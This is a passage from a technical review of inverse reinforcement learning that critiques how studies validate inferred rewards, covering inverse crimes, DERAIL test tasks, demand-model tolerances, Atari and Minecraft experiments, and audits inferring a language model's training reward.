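|---|---|---|---|
| exact | exact | 90% | 1.00 |
| leaky | leaky | 57% | 1.00 |
| exact | leaky | 90% | 1.37 |
| leaky | exact | 57% | 0.73 |

When the demonstrator and the learner both use the leaky planner, the learner recovers the reward perfectly, and a calibration histogram would be flat. When the demonstrator plans exactly, the same learner overestimates the meal's worth by 37 per cent. An agent that planned well with this inflated reward would walk up to ten steps for the meal, although it is worth walking only seven.

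A predictive check can mislead in the same way if it uses the leaky planner. Given a meal worth 1.37, that planner predicts that the demonstrator will choose the meal 90 per cent of the time, which matches the data. An exact planner predicts 99 per cent for the same reward, so the check correctly fails.

Researchers who infer causes from physical measurements call this mistake an inverse crime. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) defines it as using the same, or nearly the same, theoretical ingredients to create synthetic data and to invert them. The researchers who coined the term wanted the solver that creates the data to have no connection to the one that inverts them, though Wirgin questions whether tests that share ingredients are always trivial. Such tests can hide differences between methods. *Sediment Concentration Estimation via Multiscale Inverse Problem and Stochastic Homogenization*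 (2025) simulated measurements of sediment in water and found that both methods it compared reconstructed the sediment well when the data came from the same simplified model.

The usual remedy is to generate the data with a more accurate solver. *Modified Tikhonov regularization for identifying several sources* (2020) simulated its data on a 64-by-64 mesh and did the inference on a 32-by-32 one. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, which is about imaging the inside of a body from electrical measurements, adds that the finer mesh should not simply subdivide the coarser one. It still recommends starting with the same solver for both simulation and inference, because a program that fails even this easy test has a basic fault.

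The generator should be stronger than the solver used for inference, as well as different from it. In the last row of the table, the test fails even though the inference is perfect, because the demonstrator planned badly. A weaker generator can still test how sensitive a method is to the choice of solver. *AdjointFlow* (2026) did this for seismic imaging and found that generating the test data with a less accurate solver had a negligible effect.

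In inverse reinforcement learning, a stronger generator of demonstrations might search deeper, train its policy for longer or run value iteration to convergence. Kurzer and colleagues instead generated their traffic demonstrations with the same tree search they used for inference. Kim and colleagues simulated participants using the fitted model's own policies and kept those policies fixed during the refit, so the test could not reveal errors in them. They recommend repeating the test through the whole pipeline with independently generated agents.

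### Small tasks that isolate one fault

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a set of tiny tasks, each meant to test one thing. The demonstrations came from an optimal policy, which they calculated by value iteration where the states could be listed and wrote by hand elsewhere. Each algorithm received 500,000 steps of demonstrations and the same number of steps for its own training, and they ran it 15 times. Three of the tasks separate causes that people in this dispute often confuse.

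RiskyPath tests the human model. It has four states and offers the choice that Gleave and Toyer warned about, between a safe route and a risky shortcut. The original maximum entropy method, which uses the path formula, did poorly, while maximum causal entropy did well. Both methods use tables in an environment this small, so neither weak planning nor scarce data can explain the difference.

InitShift tests how algorithms handle situations the demonstrations don't cover. The demonstrator starts at the top of a small tree and turns right twice to reach the best leaf. The learner starts on the left branch, where the demonstrator never goes, and must choose between leaves worth 1 and −1. Every algorithm that relied on demonstrations failed. Those that could attach reward to actions did worse than chance, because they had learned to value turning right, but the better leaf on this branch is on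 the left. An algorithm that learned from comparisons between its own attempts succeeded.

The EarlyTerm test exposes a programming error. The agent can move between two states until a limit of ten steps, or end the episode early. In one version every step gives a reward of 1, so the agent should continue. In the other every step gives a reward of -1, so the agent should stop. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first version and did worse than random in the second. A third implementation did the opposite.

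Many programs assign zero value to the end of an episode. Whatever the demonstrator did, the agent then prolongs the episode if the learned reward is positive everywhere and ends it if the reward is negative everywhere. In a larger task where the goal is to stay alive, an agent with a positively biased reward could score well without learning anything from the demonstrations. This fault comes from how the program treats the end of an episode, not from the human model or the evidence, and a stronger planner would only pursue the biased reward more efficiently.

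DERAIL is a limited test of inference because it scores the policy each algorithm learns, and an algorithm can learn a good policy and still have a bad reward. Freire and colleagues also left most settings at their defaults, so some failures may be due to poor tuning. As a control, they trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the true reward. Even that algorithm did not always reach the expert's level on a list-sorting task, so a low score on that task does not show that the learned reward was wrong.

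### Loose inner loops in demand models

Economists have directly tested the effect of an inaccurate inner loop. A standard demand model, published by Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes in 1995, infers buyers' tastes from market shares. For each candidate set of tastes, an inner loop finds the hidden appeal each product must have for the predicted shares to match the real ones. The loop repeats a calculation until successive answers differ by less than a set tolerance, so a looser tolerance saves time.

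Dubé, Fox and Su (2012), in *Improving the Numerical Performance of ... Demand Estimation*, varied this tolerance while keeping the data and model fixed. They used 100 starting points for one simulated data set and 50 for a set of cereal sales data. The table gives the average estimated price elasticity, which is the percentage change in a product's sales when its price rises by 1 per cent.

| Method | Simulated data (truth −5.68) | Cereal data |
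|---|---|---|
| Tight inner loop (10⁻¹⁴) | −5.77 | −7.43 |
| Loose inner loop (10⁻⁴) | −7.24 | −3.82 |
| Loose inner loop and loose stopping rule for the outer search | −7.49 | −3.69 |
| Tight inner loop, simplex search | not tested | −3.84 |

With the loose inner loop, buyers appeared too sensitive to price in one data set and only about half as sensitive as they really were in the other. Under a normal stopping rule, the outer search at least never reported convergence. Researchers may respond by loosening that rule too. When it was loosened, 54 per cent of the runs on the simulated data and 76 per cent on the cereal data reported convergence. The estimates from those cereal runs had a standard deviation of only 0.07, so their close agreement would have falsely reassured a researcher who tried many starting points.

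The last row shows that the answer alone can mislead someone diagnosing a fault. A simplex search, which uses no derivatives, got stuck in the wrong place even with a tight inner loop, and its average was almost the same as the loose loop's. In the terms of the error inequality, optimisation error produced almost the same average as approximation error.

Larger samples do not remove the inner loop's error. Dubé, Fox and Su estimate in their slides, *Numerical Performance of BLP*, that a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ leaves an error of around 10⁻³ in the estimates. The fit changes very little near its best point, so a tiny error in measuring the fit can move that point by much more.

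In separate speed tests, Dubé and colleagues deliberately committed an inverse crime. They used the same 1,000 random draws to simulate the market and to estimate the model, so that sampling error would cancel and not affect the comparison of algorithms. This is legitimate because they were not testing the sampling.

Other economists agree about the danger but differ on how much of it comes from the model itself. *Estimation of Random-Coefficient Demand Models* (Knittel and Metaxoglou, 2014) found that optimisers often stopped at points that were not optimal, and that the resulting economic predictions varied. Conlon and Gortmaker (2020) later concluded that multiple optima are rare when the data determine the answer well. Dubé and colleagues had likewise reached the same solution from all 50 starting points on the cereal data once they used tight tolerances and a good optimiser.

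The parallel with inverse reinforcement learning is closest when buyers can wait for prices to fall, because estimation then requires another inner loop to solve a Bellman equation. Dubé and colleagues warn that this loop may make the numerical problems worse. They recommend replacing the inner loops with a joint search over tastes, values and hidden appeal, with the equations as constraints. In their static tests, this almost always gave the same estimates as the tight inner loop. Agreement between two such different calculations is a useful check even when nobody knows the true answer.

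### From small environments to large ones

An economist can tighten a solver's tolerance to 10⁻¹⁴, but nobody can solve Go that precisely. Researchers usually test recovery in a small environment and then apply the method to a large one. Faults such as the one EarlyTerm exposes are in the code, so they are likely to persist at any size. A pass is less likely to hold in a larger environment, because a planner's errors can grow with the environment. The leaky planner makes the learner overestimate the meal's worth by 11 per cent when the meal is two steps away, 37 per cent at four steps and 187 per cent at eleven.

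An approximation can work in one setting and fail in another even when the size stays the same. Talts and colleagues tested a fast method for mapping HIV in Kenya, where about 5.4 per cent of people were infected, and found only a slight bias. They judged that the same method would be inappropriate in Australia, where the figure was 0.1 per cent, because a survey there would find too few cases.

Published tests tend to become weaker as the tasks get larger. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks its distribution over rewards against a reliable sampler in small random grids, but in Atari games it evaluates the behaviour the method produces. Chen and colleagues trained policies on their recovered rewards in a maze and a simulated kitchen, but in two higher-dimensional tasks they tested only whether the reward could be used to distinguish good trajectories from bad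 ones. A reward can pass that test and still have a maximum in a region that no recorded trajectory visits.

*IQ-Learn* (2021) compared its reward with the true one on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found a correlation of 0.99 between the totals for whole episodes. For GAIL, the correlation was 0.90. Totals can agree even if the rewards for individual steps are wrong. The direct comparison with classical maximum entropy inference was on a small grid.

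Simulation-based calibration never compares the algorithm's answer with the exact posterior, so it needs no exact solver in most statistical models, where simulating data is easy and only inference is hard. In inverse reinforcement learning, however, simulating a demonstration requires planning with the chosen reward, which is the step that has become too difficult to do exactly. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) describes the procedure with one model that generates the data and another that the algorithm fits, and guarantees even ranks only if the two are the same. If the generator is approximate, uneven ranks may come from errors in either planner, and the ranks may also be even because both planners have the same weakness.

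For the entropy model, researchers can avoid planning by choosing the demonstrator's policy π first and deriving the reward from it. They also choose a value v for every state, and π and v can both be neural networks. The formula from Cao and colleagues then gives a reward for which π is exactly the policy that the entropy model implies, however large the environment is. The researchers can sample demonstrations from π, run the inference algorithm on them and compare the inferred reward with the known one.

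The choice of v determines how demanding the test is. If v is zero everywhere, a planner that looks only one step ahead is already exact, so almost any planner would pass. Rewards made in this way also tend to be nonzero at every step. A planner that works well with them might still fail in a game like Go, where the only reward comes at the end.

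## Published failures with more than one possible cause

Exact planning is infeasible in most video games, robot simulators and language tasks, so it is hard to find the cause of a wrong reward there. A fix often changes two parts of the algorithm at once, and researchers usually evaluate a policy rather than the reward itself. Several researchers point out these problems in their own work.

### Video games

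*Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) tested AIRL on Catcher, where a paddle catches falling blocks, and on Enduro, an Atari racing game. The demonstrations were eight runs by a program trained on the true reward. When AIRL was adapted to read images but otherwise changed little, the learner scored zero in Enduro, the same as random play, while the demonstrator scored over 400.

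The researchers suspected that the discriminator was memorising the demonstrations. They gave it a larger sample of the learner's own play at each update, kept the average and spread of the reward constant, and in some runs replaced the images with a compressed version. In Catcher, the learner then nearly matched the demonstrator. In Enduro, it learned to accelerate and stay on the road but still hit other cars, and its score remained far below the demonstrator's.

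To collect the larger sample, Tucker and colleagues ran more rounds of policy training before each discriminator update, which also gave the policy more time to catch up with the reward. The improvement could therefore come from less overfitting or from the policy lagging less. They note that one could vary the two separately but leave this to later work.

Their measurements give some reason to suspect lag. In Enduro, compressed images with a sample of 1,024 frames led to less overfitting than raw images with about 16,000, yet sample size affected play more than compression did. Tucker and colleagues suggest that a larger sample has other benefits, and extra policy training could be one. (EvIL later found that policy resets, which also reduce lag, helped more than storing past runs.)

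Human bias cannot explain the failure in Enduro, because the demonstrator was a program. One possible cause is that eight runs were too little evidence. Another is the learner's use of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard trial-and-error method, to train its policy. PPO had also trained the demonstrator, so it can learn the game when the reward is fixed, but it may work less well when the reward keeps changing.

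Even a high score in Enduro would not have shown that AIRL had recovered the reward. The researchers scored only the policy trained alongside the reward, and in PointMaze such policies did well although the learned rewards were bad. The Enduro discriminator also took the player's actions as input, and in that case AIRL's ideal reward is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities, which only restates the policy.

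A learned reward can go wrong in a game even when the learning method uses no human model or inner loop. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward directly from an expert's play. In one 11-by-11 grid, the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal in one of two corners. The network's predictions matched the true reward, but because the agent covers the goal on arrival, the network had learned to output 1 whenever the next image showed no goal. When the researchers deleted the goal from the image, the network still output nearly 1. When they put goals in both corners and the agent reached one, it output about 0.

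A policy trained on this reward did almost as well in the two-goal grid as one trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal earned about 0 and everything else slightly less, so the agent still preferred the goal. Michaud and colleagues describe an environment where this reward would fail. If some object there made all the goals vanish, the agent would head for that object.

They also trained networks on two Atari games with the score visible on screen. They then trained new policies with PPO for 10 million steps, with the score either shown or hidden.

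| Game | Return, trained on true reward | Return, trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The Seaquest network relied on the score display, and its output became much noisier when the display was hidden. The Breakout network mainly followed the ball, and its output stayed correct. Yet the Seaquest policy's share of the true-reward return went up when the score was hidden, although the networks' outputs would suggest more harm there than in Breakout.

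The low returns may come from wrong outputs in states the expert never visited, or from PPO's difficulty with a slightly noisy reward. They may also be partly due to chance, since the table has only one number for each condition. Michaud and colleagues warn that a bad policy may reflect either a bad reward or failed training. They already had the policies needed for Ng's helicopter test, which could have revealed failed training.

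### People and programs as demonstrators

A program trained on the true reward is a convenient demonstrator, but results obtained with its demonstrations may not carry over to human ones. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents with methods related to GAIL and AIRL, varying more than 50 design choices. They had demonstrations from both people and a trained program for two tasks with a simulated five-fingered hand, opening a door and hammering a nail. The learner received only every twentieth step of 11 demonstrations, which is 110 steps in total for runs of 200 steps.

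The best design depended on whether the program or humans supplied the demonstrations. Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the demonstrator. AIRL's reward formula, log D − log(1 − D), worked best with the program's demonstrations, but −log(1 − D) did better with human ones. Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller discriminators, slower discriminator training and more regularisation (measures against overfitting). Orsini and colleagues conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones.

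Human irrationality may not be what spoiled the inference, because the two sets of demonstrations also differed in other ways, most of which the researchers list. People could end the task when they liked, while every run by the learner lasted 200 steps. In the door task, people sometimes stopped just before the door was fully open, which is where the score is highest. Some of the hammer demonstrations had low scores and had probably failed. People also paused to think, so they did not always act the same way in the same state.

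Only the pauses and the failures are departures from rational choice. The freedom to stop is a mismatch in the available options, like those Freedman and colleagues studied, and it could by itself explain why the best formula changed. AIRL's formula gives an unlimited penalty for visiting a state the demonstrator never visits, whereas −log(1 − D) limits the penalty. A learner that has to fill 200 steps may be unable to avoid such states if the person finished sooner. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is why limiting the penalty helps. Termination bias is a less likely explanation, because all the learner's runs had the same length.

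The greater need for regularisation also suggests a shortage of data. A hundred or so steps may be enough to represent a consistent program but too few to represent a varied group of people. To separate these explanations, researchers could use demonstrations from a trained program that is free to end the task early. If these reproduced the human results, irrationality would not be needed to explain them. The study scored policies but did not examine the recovered rewards, and Orsini and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from two tasks.

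### Tree search in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, changed the planner in a large environment while keeping the human model fixed. Their assistant helps someone build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. It cannot see the plan and has to infer it from the person's actions, out of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the assistant acts while it infers the plan, and it learns from simulated people whose plans are known during training.

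The simulated person in the main comparison was a network trained to imitate human players. The researchers used the same network for training and testing, so the human model was correct and misspecification could not cause a failure.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 200 |
| PPO, basic version | 0.0% | 203 |
| PPO, best version | 7.2% | 191 |
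| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |

AssistanceZero predicts the plan with one part of its network and chooses actions by tree search. It still built 27.3 per cent of the house when tested without tree search, so its advantage came from training. A PPO-trained builder also did well when it could see the plan, finishing 99 per cent of the house within ten minutes.

The gap between the assistants is therefore computational, but it could come from predicting the plan badly or from acting badly on an uncertain prediction. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO struggled because it had to learn both prediction and action from one noisy signal. When they gave the best PPO version separate training in predicting the plan, its share of the building fell from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent. This suggests that prediction was not the only problem, but that share doesn't measure how good the predictions were. Giving a PPO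 assistant AssistanceZero's predictions would be a more direct test.

Differences in the amount of training and in memory could also have contributed. AssistanceZero trained on about 8.2 million steps and PPO on 4.9 million. The best PPO version also had no memory of earlier steps, and AssistanceZero built nothing useful when the researchers removed its memory. Memory alone was not enough, though, since the basic PPO version had it.

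Laidlaw and colleagues also kept AssistanceZero fixed and varied the human model. Human models trained only to maximise reward predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants, while models that combined imitation with planning produced the best. Working alone for five minutes, one of the combined models built 44 per cent of the house, close to the 42 per cent that people built. A reward-maximising model built 96 per cent. An assistant trained with the 44 per cent model also helped real people. Sixteen participants rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant.

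Both the planner and the human model mattered. But the PPO assistants trained only with the imitation model, so it is unknown whether a better human model would have helped PPO as much as it helped AssistanceZero. The experiment by Shah and colleagues also left one combination untested.

### Inferring a language model's training goal

Researchers can train a language model on a known reward and then try to recover that reward from the model's outputs. *IR³* notes that such audits are still uncommon. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then inferred a reward that was a weighted sum of the numbers the original model uses to represent a text.

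The recovered rewards identified toxic sentences with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. Training on the true reward lowered the smaller model's estimated probability of toxic output from 12.4 per cent to 6.7 per cent, and training on the recovered reward lowered it to 6.2 per cent. When the original training had gone badly, the smaller model's recovered reward did no better than chance, and training on it raised the probability to 16.5 per cent. Joselowitz and colleagues conclude that the method can detect flawed training.

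The learner infers the reward from pairs of texts, one from the trained model and one from the original model. This requires no planning, but it does assume a link between reward and behaviour. Suppose training maximises the reward R minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. At the optimum, the probability of each text is its original probability multiplied by exp(R / β) and rescaled. If someone sees texts a and b for the same prompt, one from each model in random order, the probability that a came from the trained model is

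1 / (1 + exp(−[R(a) − R(b)] / β))

This is the Boltzmann rule for a choice between two texts, so the assumed model is exactly right if training reached its optimum. If training stopped early or went badly, the pairs reflect what the model actually learned, which may be far from what it was trained to do. A recovered reward can then describe the model's behaviour correctly and still disagree with the toxicity classifier. Low accuracy could therefore result from either incomplete or poor training or failed inference.

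Joselowitz and colleagues also describe sorting the texts, pairing non-toxic ones from the trained model with toxic ones from the original model. Such pairs would teach a learner to detect toxicity whatever the trained model's goal had been. The chance-level result after bad training suggests that the sorting was imperfect, so the model's behaviour had some influence. Repeating the procedure on a model trained for an unrelated goal would measure that influence. If the recovered reward still detected toxicity, it would mostly reflect the sorting.

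The researchers attribute the variety among their recovered rewards to ambiguity. For example, eight rewards classified sentences about equally well but gave them quite different scores. These came from 60 rewards saved during 60 passes through the data, so they may differ simply because the optimiser had not converged. Differences among the rewards from several independent runs, each continued until the reward stopped changing, would be better evidence of ambiguity.

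Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, report better rewards when the learner emphasises pairs that it ranks wrongly or nearly wrongly. They credit this to a smaller set of feasible rewards. Their theorem also requires the preferred text in each such pair to win by a fixed margin. But multiplying any reward that already ranks the pairs correctly by a large enough number meets the margin without changing any preference. The margin therefore removes little real ambiguity unless something limits the size of the reward's weights. The improvement could instead come from better optimisation on the hard pairs.

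Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards. They split the pairs into five rounds and use each round's distribution as the prior for the next. For a model with a billion parameters, the log-determinant of the distribution's covariance, a measure of its spread, was −196 with a single round and −897 with five, at similar accuracy. They interpret the drop as a large reduction in ambiguity. This model represents a text with 2,048 numbers, so the variance of a typical weight fell by about 29 per cent.

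A narrower distribution can also come from the approximation. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same answer whether the data arrive together or in rounds, so any difference on the same data would be a computational error. Bou and colleagues also treat the uncertainties in the weights as independent. Suppose two features always change together, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, its correct variance never falls below 0.5, because one weight can rise as the other falls. Treating the weights as independent instead gives a variance that shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

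Bou and colleagues defend their uncertainty estimates by citing a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. But when the reward is a weighted sum of features with independent weights, the variance grows with distance from the centre of the data largely by construction.

The rewards did improve over the rounds. A policy trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by producing repetitive, broken text, while rewards from later rounds worked about as well as the true one. But the first round used a fifth of the data and 3,000 optimisation steps, and the total by the fifth round was all the data and 15,000 steps, so better data coverage, better optimisation or less ambiguity could explain the improvement. For this simple kind of reward, the exact distribution has a single peak, so a long Markov chain could probably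 sample it accurately and show how much of the narrowing is real.

### The missing experiments

| Study | Causes left open | Most useful missing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues | Too few demonstrations, discriminator overfitting, a policy that lags behind the reward | Vary the discriminator's sample and the amount of policy training separately |
| Michaud and colleagues | Reward errors in unvisited states, failed policy training, chance | Score the policy trained on the true reward by the learned reward |
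| Orsini and colleagues | Human inconsistency, different options, too little data | Use demonstrations from a program that can end the task early |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Poor prediction of the plan, poor action under uncertainty | Give a PPO assistant AssistanceZero's predictions |
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Sorted pairs, incomplete training of the language model, unfinished optimisation | Repeat the inference on a model trained for an unrelated goal |
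| Bou and colleagues | Approximate inference, amount of data, unfinished optimisation | Sample the exact distribution with a long Markov chain |
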